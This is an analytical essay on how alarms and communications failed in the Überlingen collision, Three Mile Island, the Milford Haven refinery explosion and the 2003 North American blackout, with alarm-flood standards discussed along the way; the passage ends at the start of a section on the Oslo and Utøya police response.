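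Both TCAS units worked as designed. The traffic advisory came at 21:34:42. Seven seconds later the Zurich controller, who had finally seen the conflict, told the Tupolev to descend quickly. His transmission took almost eight seconds, and just as it ended TCAS issued resolution advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed at once. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that the advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller, and the crew kept descending.

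At 21:35:03 the controller repeated his instruction because nobody had acknowledged the first one. This strengthened the Tupolev crew's conviction that they were right. He then told them that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and returned to the Airbus, whose crew had called twice. At 21:35:19 the Boeing's pilots reported that they were descending on a TCAS advisory. The Airbus crew called on the other frequency at the same time, and the controller didn't hear the Boeing's report. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, and it did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24. The Boeing and the Tupolev collided eight seconds later.

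The BFU concludes that either protection would probably have worked alone. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the TCAS advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. The controller's instruction, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not told the Boeing to descend as well. Multiplying failure rates, even with a correction for dependence, estimates how often the backup also misses the danger. It leaves out accidents like this one, in which the controller and TCAS both caught the danger, within seven seconds of each other, and gave incompatible instructions.

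The Tupolev's crew had some reason to trust the controller. Their operations manual described his instructions as the most important tool for avoiding collisions, though it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which readers could easily take to mean that the controller had priority. International rules left the choice to the pilot. TCAS had no automatic link to the ground, so the controller could learn of an advisory only by radio, from crews who were busy carrying it out.

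### Would a working telephone have been enough?

The answer depends on which call is considered and how early it came. The table compares the times of the main events with the last moment for a routine instruction (21:33:49) and the time of the collision.

| Time | Event | Relative to last routine instruction | Time before collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21:30:11 | Tupolev calls Zurich at the Boeing's level | 3 min 38 s before | 5 min 21 s |
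| about 21:33:00 | Visual alert would have appeared | about 50 s before | about 2 min 30 s |
| 21:33:24 | Karlsruhe's alert | 25 s before | 2 min 8 s |
| 21:33:36 | Karlsruhe's first call | 13 s before | 1 min 56 s |
| 21:34:37 | Main telephone back in service | 48 s after | 55 s |
| 21:34:49 | Controller tells the Tupolev to descend | 1 min after | 43 s |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS resolution advisories | 1 min 7 s after | 36 s |
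| 21:35:00 | Audible alert in Zurich | 1 min 11 s after | 32 s |

If Karlsruhe's first call had gone through, the controller would have had 13 seconds to pick up the telephone, understand the message, find the two aircraft and give the instruction. His actual instruction took almost eight seconds to say, so he would almost certainly have been too late to keep the required separation.

Preventing the collision would have been much easier. If the controller had answered promptly, he could have begun his instruction at 21:34:06, half a minute after the call. If the crew had started down seven seconds later at a normal 1,000 feet per minute, the Tupolev would have been 1,000 feet lower by 21:35:13, 19 seconds before the collision.

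An earlier descent would probably also have removed the contradiction with TCAS. BFU explains that TCAS directed the Boeing to descend because it was already some 25 to 50 feet lower, and the logic avoids making aircraft cross each other's altitude. If the Tupolev had been clearly below the Boeing by 21:34:56, any advisory it received should have been to keep descending. An instruction only ten or fifteen seconds earlier than the real one might have been enough.

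A call from Karlsruhe could well have saved both aircraft, but only during the minute or so when the phone line was dead. When a call first rang in Zurich, at 21:34:44, the controller was five seconds from acting on his own, and answering might have delayed him. Even if a call had got through earlier, he might have let it ring, because he was switching between two radios and a faulty outgoing phone line.

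A working line to Friedrichshafen might have done more good. A short call about the Airbus would have given the controller back some of the three and a half minutes in which a routine instruction would have been enough, though it is impossible to calculate how much without the timing of his seven attempts to call. The visual alert seems more valuable than either telephone line, because it would have come earlier than Karlsruhe's call and shown him the conflict on whichever screen he was using.

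### Causes, objections and changes

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS advisory. It also named three systemic causes: the rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, Skyguide's management did not ensure that controllers staffed every open workstation throughout the night, and management had for years tolerated one controller working alone. Press coverage focused more on the individuals, as in Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*.

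Three of the countries involved objected to parts of the BFU report, and BFU published their statements in the appendices. Russia argued that the crew could not follow TCAS because they had already descended to 35,500 feet and the controller had reported traffic above them. This doesn't fit the timing of the first advisory to climb, which came when they had barely left 36,000 feet, about 17 seconds before the controller mentioned the other aircraft's level. Switzerland wanted to add that the Tupolev had descended through its assigned level, though the collision happened only 110 feet below that level. Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, had the best objection, which was that the causes should include Skyguide's failure to assess the risks of that night's maintenance work and to staff both positions during it.

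Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow reached a similar view in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for Eurocontrol. He compared each of BFU's 19 recommendations with the causes it had named. Most matched one, and a few dealt with difficulties in the investigation itself, but two important ones, on planning maintenance and on backup telephones, had no corresponding cause. Johnson also noted that the maintenance recommendation did not explicitly mention risk assessment. BFU had found that Skyguide's own safety unit did not know about the work and that nobody had assessed the risks, but it did not include these findings in its list of causes. A reader who goes straight to that list learns about a staffing practice and a cockpit dispute, but could miss that planned maintenance had disabled the alert and the telephone at the same time.

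FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management. The training scheduled for new controllers from November 2003 covers human error and the effects of stress. BFU also asked the Swiss regulator to require at least two controllers on active duty at all times, a clear indication at the workstation when the conflict alert is unavailable, an audible alert that continues until the controller acknowledges it, and automatic diversion of incoming calls when the main telephone is off. Call diversion would have addressed Karlsruhe's problem, provided the backup line worked.

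BFU had acted early on the conflict between controller and TCAS. In October 2002 it asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to make pilots follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says, and international procedures now require this. Pilots therefore no longer have to decide within seconds which instruction to follow, as the Tupolev's crew did. But none of the 19 recommendations would allow a neighbouring centre, such as Karlsruhe, to warn aircraft directly when the responsible controller does not answer.

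## Alarm floods at Three Mile Island, 1979, and Milford Haven, 1994

At Three Mile Island Unit 2, a nuclear reactor near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, more than 100 alarms went off within minutes on 28 March 1979. The operators heard them, unlike the single audible alert in Zurich, which nobody heard. They still took over two hours to stop a leak that they could have stopped by closing one valve, and by then the fuel had begun to fail. In 1994, operators at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced an even faster flood of alarms before an explosion. That accident did much to persuade the process industries, such as refining and chemicals, to set numerical limits on alarms.

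### A stuck valve and a misleading light

The trouble at Three Mile Island began just after 4:00 a.m., when the pumps that supply water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor's cooling water, which now grew hotter and expanded, and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let some of the cooling water out. The reactor shut itself down after eight seconds, as designed. The valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

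The control panel light for this valve reflected the electrical signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's position, so when the signal changed, the operators believed the valve had closed. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. An operator soon shut one pump down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water, and he had been trained never to let the system fill completely. But the level was a poor guide to how much water the reactor held, because steam bubbles forming in the reactor were pushing water up into the tank.

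In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons, an average of 320 a minute, so the pumps at full flow would have replaced coolant faster than it was escaping. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded in its October 1979 report that leaving the pumps alone would have prevented the core damage even with the valve stuck open.

The Commission found that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant alarms and pick out the important ones. Craig Faust, one of the two operators in the room when the first alarm sounded, later testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." Some of the most important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off scale. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved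 it. An operator had complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility changed nothing.

The flood also took up the operators' time. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running, but he missed two lights showing that closed valves were blocking their water. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights. Somebody noticed the closed valves after eight minutes, and Faust opened them. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it gave the operators a second problem to work on while the first one got worse.

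Still, the operators saw several signs of the leak and found other explanations for them, so alarm noise does not fully explain why they missed it. One emergency procedure stated that a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the relief valve meant the valve was open. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of around 230°F, and the recorded data reached 285°F. But the pipe usually ran at close to 200°F because of a small leak, and he expected it to stay hot for a while after the valve had opened and closed. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump at the bottom of the containment building. A few minutes later an operator took a call from elsewhere in the plant reporting more than six feet of water in the sump, and he checked the figure on the computer. He sensibly recommended switching off the sump pumps, to avoid moving water of unknown origin out of the building,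 but did not work out where the water came from.

A better alarm system would have shown the operators those signs sooner and with less clutter. The light, the pressurizer level and their training might still have misled them.

At about 6:00 a.m. four men held a conference call about the plant. One of them, Leland Rogers of Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, remembered asking whether the operators had shut the block valve, a backup valve that could close off the leak. The operators shut it at 6:22. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and also that the crew shut it because they had run out of other ideas. Nobody has settled which of these three accounts is right, but in two of them the idea came from someone who had not spent the previous two hours working amid the alarms.

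An important warning had failed to reach the operators before the accident, when overload was not a factor. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9% power, so there was no serious harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, wrote in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, saw related dangers. Neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC passed any of this to the utilities, although they had over a year to do so.

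### A printer more than two hours behind

Besides the lights and sounds on the panels, the plant's computer typed out each alarm on a printer in order of arrival, with no way to put urgent alarms first. During the accident, alarms arrived faster than the printer could type them. At worst it was 161 minutes behind, longer than the relief valve was open. To get current information, operators had to clear the backlog, which erased the alarms still waiting to print. The President's Commission also found that the printer jammed at one point and lost valuable information.

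Luckily, investigators could fill some of the gaps using a separate data recorder that Babcock & Wilcox had installed temporarily when the plant started up and had never removed. The NRC did not require plants to have one.

The printer's 161-minute delay can't explain why the operators missed the leak. The accident began at about 4:00, so the printer could not have been that far behind until about 6:41, 19 minutes after the operators had closed the block valve. In the first few minutes, when an operator cut back the emergency pumps, the printer could have been at most a few minutes behind.

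Even a shorter delay was harmful. An alarm panel shows which alarms are on, but with 100 lit it gives little idea of which came first. The printout showed the order, which is a good clue to the cause, but it was useful only if somebody could read it in time. The backlog may have done more harm later in the morning, when managers were arriving and trying to work out what had happened. At about 8:00 a.m. the station manager, Gary Miller, knew from the radiation readings that some fuel had been damaged, but he later testified that he did not really believe the core had been substantially uncovered. The pumps did not fully cover it again until about 10:30.

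### Reaching the plant by telephone

Miller's staff declared a site emergency shortly before 7:00 a.m. and began telephoning the authorities. Their call to the NRC's regional office reached an answering service, which tried the duty officer and the deputy director at home, but both had already left for work. The NRC learned of the accident when the office opened at 7:45. The line was working and free, but the NRC had nobody on duty to take the call, so a priority button would not have helped.

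Congestion was a danger in the other direction, because outsiders and staff shared the same few lines. According to a letter of 27 April 1979 held by the NRC, the island's 145 telephones shared 17 two-way lines and six outgoing-only lines, with a further 15 lines to the company's other sites. This was presumably enough on an ordinary day. By Erlang's formula, about one call in six would fail if people wanted an average of 17 conversations at once over the two-way lines. If they wanted 34, including calls from reporters, officials and worried relatives as well as from the plant, more than half would fail.

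Nothing kept less important calls away from the operators, either. Shortly after 8:00 a.m., the news director of a local music station called the plant and asked for a public relations official. He reached the control room instead, where a man told him, "I can't talk now, we've got a problem."

A dedicated telephone network set up after the accident stayed in use for nearly a month, according to NRC (1998). The agency then established two permanent systems. The Emergency Notification System carried information about the plant's condition. It had four extensions, one of them in the control room, and lifting any receiver connected the caller to the NRC's operations centre without dialling. The Health Physics Network carried radiation data over separate circuits that worked like party lines, so a long discussion of doses would not block a report from the control room. The NRC had dedicated telephones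 at all operating reactors by August 1980.

The new lines were vulnerable to power failures because at least some of the Emergency Notification System's equipment ran on ordinary mains power. NRC's *Possible Loss of Emergency Notification System (ENS) with Loss of Offsite Power* (1980) describes two plants that lost their emergency line when they lost outside power, Davis-Besse in October 1979 and Indian Point in New York in June 1980. These were clear common-cause failures, because the loss of outside power, one of the events a plant most needs to report, also disabled the line for reporting it.

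Three Mile Island also had trouble with a special line, meant to improve on the ordinary telephone, during a small leak on 11 February 1980. NRC's *Telephone Network Evaluation During Incident Response on February 11, 1980* describes the incident call by call. The plant's communicator dialled the regional office on the special line and got no answer. He tried another code, and half a dozen NRC inspectors at different sites picked up. The sound was so poor that the control room used a commercial telephone line as a backup to reach the NRC's trailer at the site, and staff there passed the news to the region.

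### 275 alarms at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven and disturbed several of its units. Operators shut most of them down but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997 as *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*.

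As at Three Mile Island, the refinery's operators didn't know the true position of a valve, in this case the one that let liquid out of a column called the debutaniser. It had closed during the disturbance and stayed shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the column, and the pressure rose until its relief valves opened and sent hydrocarbons towards the flare, the tall stack where a refinery burns off excess gas. The drum meant to catch any liquid on the way overfilled, and liquid surged into an outlet pipe that corrosion had weakened. The pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded at 13:23, roughly five hours after the storm had upset the plant. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries, and many more would probably have been hurt on a weekday.

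In the last 10.7 minutes the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. If they had divided the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, understand it and respond. Working quickly, at 15 seconds per alarm, they would together have needed 34 minutes.

The most important alarm was probably the one for high liquid level in the flare drum, which came about 25 minutes before the explosion. The operators did not respond to it. Alarms had been coming in for hours by then, many of them unnecessary. The final burst of 275 alarms came later, so it does not explain why the operators missed this one at first. Its main effect was to remove any realistic chance of their finding it afterwards. HSE also criticised the screens, which gave no overview of the process. The operators could look at each part of the plant but could not easily see that more was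 flowing into the debutaniser than out of it.

The designers had given high priority to 87% of the unit's 2,040 alarms. If the final burst had the same mix, about 239 of its 275 alarms were high priority, or one every 2.7 seconds, so an operator would have gained almost nothing by ignoring the rest. If only 5% of alarms had been high priority, the burst would have included about 14 of them, or one every 47 seconds. Two people could have read them all, though that would still have been hard work in an emergency. A real flood won't match the overall mix exactly, because one fault tends to set off related alarms.

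An earlier change to the plant had made the drum alarm more important. The refinery had replaced the automatic high-capacity pumping that emptied the drum with an arrangement that needed an operator to intervene when a lot of liquid arrived. Nobody had properly assessed what would happen in a major upset, when the operator would have to intervene just as alarms were most likely to be arriving in large numbers. HSE recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to a control system alarm, which seems to me the most useful lesson of the accident.

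### The limits that followed

Two years after HSE's report, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a body of industrial companies, published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191. It is now in its fourth edition, from 2024. The American standard ISA-18.2, last revised in 2016, and the international standard IEC 62682, revised in 2022, take a similar approach. EEMUA's benchmarks for one operator are roughly these:

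| Situation | Alarms reaching one operator | EEMUA's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal running | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| Normal running | 1 every 2 minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| Normal running | 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Normal running | Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| First 10 minutes of a major upset | More than 100 | Excessive; operator likely to abandon the alarm system |
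| First 10 minutes of a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First 10 minutes of a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |

Under ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, an alarm flood begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below about five in ten minutes. The standards recommend that operators spend less than about 1% of their time in floods, and that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The alarm rate in Milford Haven's final burst was about 26 times the flood threshold if one operator handled all the alarms, or 13 times if the two operators shared them equally. Faust's wish to throw away the alarm panel at Three Mile Island is consistent with the worst category in the table.

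The numbers come mostly from engineering judgment. EEMUA drew on the experience of member companies and on *The Management of Alarm Systems* (1998), Bransby and Jenkinson's survey for HSE of what operators had to deal with and how they coped. This is reasonable evidence that one alarm a minute is too many, but it can't show that ten in ten minutes is safe and twelve is not. The standards present their figures as approximate targets that depend on the plant and the operator. The threshold is also generous, because an operator who needs two minutes per alarm can fall far behind at rates that don't officially count as a flood. Later laboratory tests only partly support these limits.

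Many plants have had alarm rates well above the recommended limits. Bransby and Jenkinson found an average of about one alarm every two minutes in normal running, five times the rate that EEMUA considers very likely acceptable. In the 2000s, the software company Matrikon circulated a comparison showing averages of six alarms per ten minutes in oil and gas and nine in petrochemicals. These figures are weak evidence about plants today because they are old and Matrikon sold software to fix the problem.

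A plant could also meet the recommended long-run rate of about 150 alarms a day even if all 150 arrived within ten minutes, so the standards count floods separately.

### Can suppression hide the alarm that matters?

Removing unnecessary alarms lowers the everyday alarm rate fairly quickly but does less for floods, in which most alarms may be valid. If a compressor stops, for instance, the flow and pressure downstream drop, and each may set off its own alarm. The operator needs to know that the compressor has stopped and gains little from the other alarms. Engineers can therefore program the system to show the compressor alarm and suppress the alarms that result from it until the compressor is running again. The standards allow this. They also let operators temporarily silence a nuisance alarm, which is known as shelving, provided the system records this and restores the alarm after a set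 time.

Designers may suppress the wrong alarm, and both accidents suggest how. At Milford Haven, the high level in the flare drum was a consequence of the trouble in the debutaniser, so a rule that showed only the first cause might have hidden the alarm the operators needed. At Three Mile Island, an engineer might easily have decided to suppress the drain-pipe temperature alarm after the relief valve opened, because the pipe would naturally be hot for a while. Zewe reasoned the same way and was wrong. The software would have hidden the alarm based on the same mistaken assumption, leaving him no reading to reconsider.

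These are good objections to careless suppression, and most have a fairly practical answer. An alarm should stay visible if it requires its own action, even if engineers can explain its cause. A full flare drum needs emptying whatever happened upstream, so its alarm should stay visible, but a low-flow alarm caused by a stopped compressor usually requires no separate action. Suppression should also rely on measurements of the equipment itself, and it should expire after a set time. A rule based on the signal sent to the relief valve at Three Mile Island would have treated the valve as closed, as the indicator light showed. If the system had suppressed the pipe alarm for ten minutes after the valve opened, the alarm would have returned at about 4:10, more than two hours before anyone shut the block valve.

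The time limit is the hardest part to get right, because a short one brings the alarms back during the flood and a long one could outlast the emergency. Designers also can't foresee every combination of faults, and the crew at Three Mile Island said they had never encountered theirs in operation or in training. But showing every alarm doesn't avoid the problem, because operators who receive one every 2.3 seconds will ignore most of them. They will choose which to ignore in a hurry, with no record of what they skipped. I would rather have engineers make that choice in advance and test it against past upsets, as long as alarms that need their own response are always shown.

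## The failed alarm system in the North American blackout, 2003

At about 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven, who had too many alarms, FirstEnergy's operators had none, and they didn't realise it for well over an hour. During that time the company lost three of its main transmission lines. A fourth line disconnected just before 16:06, and within seven minutes the failure had spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. About 50 million people lived in the affected area. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), estimates of the cost in the United States alone range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

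### What the alarms were for

Nobody can watch every switch and voltage on a power network at once, so equipment at substations and power plants sends readings to a central computer system, typically every few seconds. Alarm software checks the readings and raises an alarm if a switch changes position or a measurement, such as the power flowing along a line, passes a set limit. FirstEnergy's operators relied on the software's sounds, screen messages and printed log to learn what had changed.

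The operators most needed to know when a line had tripped, meaning that automatic switches had disconnected it, usually because of a short circuit. When a line trips, its power shifts immediately to other lines, which may then be close to their limits. Industry rules gave operators 30 minutes after such a loss to rearrange the system so that it could survive the next one, but they couldn't start until they knew about the first.

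### How the failure spread

The alarm program kept running but never finished processing one event, so new readings piled up behind it until they overflowed the memory set aside for them. The rest of the computer system mostly went on collecting accurate data and sending it to FirstEnergy's neighbours. The table gives the main events in local time.

| Time | Event | News that reached the operators |
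| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm | None |
| 14:20–14:25 | Some remote terminals fail; the system pages computer staff | Calls about failed terminals |
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | A neighbouring utility calls at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | Main server fails; the system pages computer staff | None |
| 14:54 | Backup server fails; the system pages computer staff | Screens slow down, with no explanation |
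| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line trips and stays off | None |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server; alarms stay frozen | None |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line trips and stays off | Several calls from 15:35 |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton line trips and stays off | The neighbouring utility calls at 15:45 |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star line trips and the wider collapse begins | |

The Task Force could not say whether the main server failed because of the stalled alarm program, data queuing for the remote terminals, or both. FirstEnergy's backup server was already running and took over automatically at 14:41. But the alarm program was still stalled when it was transferred, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout* attributes the second failure to the backlog of unprocessed events. The two explanations are compatible, since a stalled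 program can't clear a backlog.

A backup server protects well against a broken disk or power supply because it has its own, but it does little against a fault in the software or data it copies from the first server. If the backup takes over a stalled program every time, the two servers are no more reliable against that fault than one. The 2003 alarm failure was a common-cause failure, and the automatic switch to the backup helped spread it.

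Losing both servers also slowed the operators' screens. A display that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Paper charts that plotted the power system's condition kept scrolling, but their pens stayed at the last valid reading and drew straight lines, which could easily be mistaken for a steady system. There is no sign that any operator noticed or reported this.

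### A programming fault a few milliseconds wide

FirstEnergy's system was an XA/21, made by General Electric (GE) and in service since 1995. About eight weeks after the blackout, GE traced the stall to a race condition (The Register, 2004). Two parts of the software could write to the same data at the same moment, which corrupted it.

Programs normally use a lock to prevent two processes from writing to the same data at once. The lock makes the second process wait until the first has finished. A coding error in the XA/21 let two processes write at the same time, which corrupted the data, just as two clerks writing on the same line of a list would make both entries unreadable. This happened only if the processes' timing matched to within milliseconds. To reproduce the failure, GE's engineers had to slow the software with deliberate delays while feeding it alarms.

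Faults caused by two programs writing at the same time tend to show up when a system is busy. If each program writes r times a second at random moments, and each write takes w seconds, the writes overlap about 2r²w times a second, so ten times the traffic produces a hundred times as many overlaps. Heavy load may have contributed to the failure in Ohio, where a power plant had shut down at 13:31 and voltages were falling. But FirstEnergy's main lines had not yet begun to trip when the alarms failed at 14:14, and the fault also needed a rare combination of events, so load is only a partial explanation.

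A FirstEnergy spokesman said that the fault had never shown itself before that day, according to Electricity Forum. That may be true of this fault, but the alarms had failed before in other ways. One employee who had worked as an operator told the Task Force's investigators that alarms were often slow or failed completely, and that the failure on 14 August did not surprise him. The company still had nothing in place to tell operators when the alarms failed.

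### The page that reached technicians but not operators

FirstEnergy's computer system automatically paged the company's computer staff when remote terminals failed, and again at 14:41 and 14:54. The staff responded and had the main server running by 15:08. Their diagnostic checks showed that all the expected programs were running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program still produced no alarms.

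A telephone call to the control room would probably have exposed the mistake, but the Task Force found no indication that the computer staff told the operators anything when they began work at 14:54 or when they finished. FirstEnergy later said that the staff had not known the alarms were down, but the Task Force judged that they would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms. They could reasonably have believed that the restart had brought the alarms back. Even so, for 14 minutes they had good reason to think the operators had no alarms, and they didn't warn them.

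A warning at 14:54 would have come 11 minutes before the first of the three lines failed for good. The operators could then have checked their displays by hand for changes, which is slow but much better than waiting for alarms that would not come.

At 15:42 an operator finally called the computer staff and told them, "I think we've got something seriously sick." In another passage of the report, the computer staff tell the operators about the problem, but the recorded call supports the first version. The log at one operator's desk has an entry about the loss of alarms at 14:14, though he may have written it afterwards.

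Only shutting down and restarting the whole system would clear the fault, but the operators decided against it at that point because they would have had even less information during the restart. The staff tried restarting just the two servers, which took both out of service from 15:46 to 15:59 and probably slowed the screens again as the operators were starting to understand what was happening. A full restart early the next morning restored the alarms.

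### The callers who got through

At Überlingen, Karlsruhe's controllers could not reach Zurich by telephone. FirstEnergy's callers did get through, but the operators discounted what they heard.

American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility that owned part of the Star–South Canton line, called at 14:32 to ask about the line's brief trip five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had seen nothing. The line had already reconnected, so its switches would have appeared in their normal position. The only clue that the alarms had failed was that the trip was missing from the alarm log. AEP called again at 15:19, after confirming the trip from equipment at its own end, and the operator replied that he had no alarms and saw no problem. A minute later AEP, also misled by FirstEnergy's silent alarms, decided to treat its own evidence as a "fluke".

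More calls came after the Hanna–Juniper line failed at 15:32. Power plant operators reported strange voltages, and another FirstEnergy control centre asked whether something had happened nearby. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the regional coordinator that oversaw FirstEnergy's part of the grid, called at 15:36 about what would happen if Hanna–Juniper failed, unaware when the call began that it already had. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a short circuit but named the wrong line. The operators could see power flowing on the line the crew had named, which added to the confusion.

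An operator can reasonably doubt a single caller. Suppose the alarm system is down 1% of the time, a working system never misses a trip, and 1 in 10 callers who report a trip is mistaken. After one report that the alarms don't confirm, the chance that the alarms are down is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9%. After two independent reports it is 50%, and after three it is 91%. If three operators take one call each, they could therefore all dismiss the reports, even though pooling them would make the operators fairly sure that the alarms had failed.

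These figures are invented, and AEP's first two calls were about the same event, so they aren't independent. But FirstEnergy's operators did keep such clues largely to themselves, which the Task Force considered the most critical reason for the delay. One of them worked across the hall from the others. They kept separate handwritten logs, had no set procedure for briefing the next shift, and had no wall map showing which lines were out. As late as 15:56, with three main lines out, an operator still thought the trouble lay elsewhere and said, "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

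### Why working alarms might not have been enough

An operator reported the computer problem at 15:42, which was 24 minutes before the Sammis–Star line tripped. The Task Force calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout in that time by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of its total load. The company had no automatic system for doing this and few switches that could do it remotely, and its operators had never trained for such an emergency on a simulator. At about 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but nobody declared an emergency or cut demand.

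Alarms also could not have prevented the first short circuits. The three lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings when they touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. A crew was trimming trees three spans away when the second line failed. FirstEnergy cleared trees around its lines every five years, which was normal in the industry, but the Task Force's specialists concluded that the industry's normal practice was not good enough.

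The Task Force sorted the causes of the Ohio failures into four groups. One was tree growth, and another was that FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not understood how vulnerable the Cleveland–Akron area was to low voltage. The alarm failure belongs to a third group, FirstEnergy's poor awareness of its own system. The Task Force blamed this mainly on the company's procedures, including its failure to test its monitoring tools after repairs and its lack of any other way to track the network's condition.

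The fourth group of causes was weak support from the organisations overseeing the grid. MISO had software that estimated the state of the network every five minutes and helped predict which failures would cause overloads. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to correct an error, forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. A colleague noticed at about 14:40, but the software then failed again because it had the wrong status for a line in southern Ohio. It was fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the collapse. MISO's alarms registered FirstEnergy's line trips, but they identified switches rather than lines, so staff had to look up which line each switch belonged to. They didn't discover that the Harding–Chamberlin line had failed until that evening.

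MISO was therefore a poor backup for FirstEnergy that afternoon. It might have warned FirstEnergy much earlier if its software had been working, but it also lacked clear authority to order FirstEnergy to act.

### The rules on alarm monitoring

FirstEnergy applied GE's fixes and brought forward its plans to replace the XA/21, according to CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*. The Task Force wanted the whole industry to adopt independent annual tests of control-room systems, standing hotlines in place of one-to-one calls during emergencies, and procedures for computer staff to tell operators about faults. Above all, it wanted the North American Electric Reliability Council's (NERC) reliability standards, which were voluntary in 2003, to be compulsory. Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005.

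A specific rule about failed alarm systems took much longer. The US energy regulator issued its order on two new NERC standards in September 2016, according to a NERC filing from that November. *TOP-010-1* requires companies that operate transmission systems or balance supply and demand to have a monitor that notifies their operators when the alarm processor fails. *IRO-018-1(i)* sets the same requirement for regional coordinators such as MISO. NERC listed the report on the 2003 blackout as background to the standards, along with a 2008 study of control-room tools and a report on a 2011 outage in the US Southwest.

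Both requirements are probably still in force in October 2026, but the most recent dated evidence is a copy of the coordinators' standard, apparently from March 2023. A company that depends on the exact wording should check NERC's current list.

The notice must go to the operators, which addresses what went wrong with FirstEnergy's pages. But the requirement sets no time limit for the notice and doesn't specify how the monitor should detect a failure. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples and allows the monitor to be part of the system it watches. A heartbeat that shows only that a program is running could have missed the 2003 failure, as the computer staff's checks did at 15:08. A better monitor would run separately, send a test event through the alarm system every few minutes, and alert the operators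 if the matching alarm didn't appear on their screens.

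## Overloaded police control rooms in Norway, 2011, and Manchester, 2017

During the attacks on Utøya in 2011 and Manchester in 2017, the police knew within minutes that they faced a serious emergency, whereas FirstEnergy's operators didn't know for over an hour that their alarms had failed. But in each attack, one officer had to run the response from a control room, and the calls and decisions came faster than one person could handle. Exercises in both countries had already exposed this weakness.

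On 22 July 2011 a right-wing extremist set off a car bomb outside government offices in Oslo at about 15:25, killing eight people. He then went to Utøya, a small island in a lake, where the Labour Party's youth wing was holding its summer camp. He killed 69 people there before police arrested him, a little over an hour after he started shooting.

Criticism of the police that day concerns several organisations. The Oslo police ran the operations centre that dealt with the bomb. Nordre Buskerud, a rural police district based in Hønefoss, was responsible for Utøya. Kripos, the national criminal investigation service, sent nationwide alerts through a system that belonged to the National Police Directorate. The independent 22 July Commission examined all of them, and Gjørv, Auglend and colleagues (2012) set out its conclusions.

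### The number plate in Oslo

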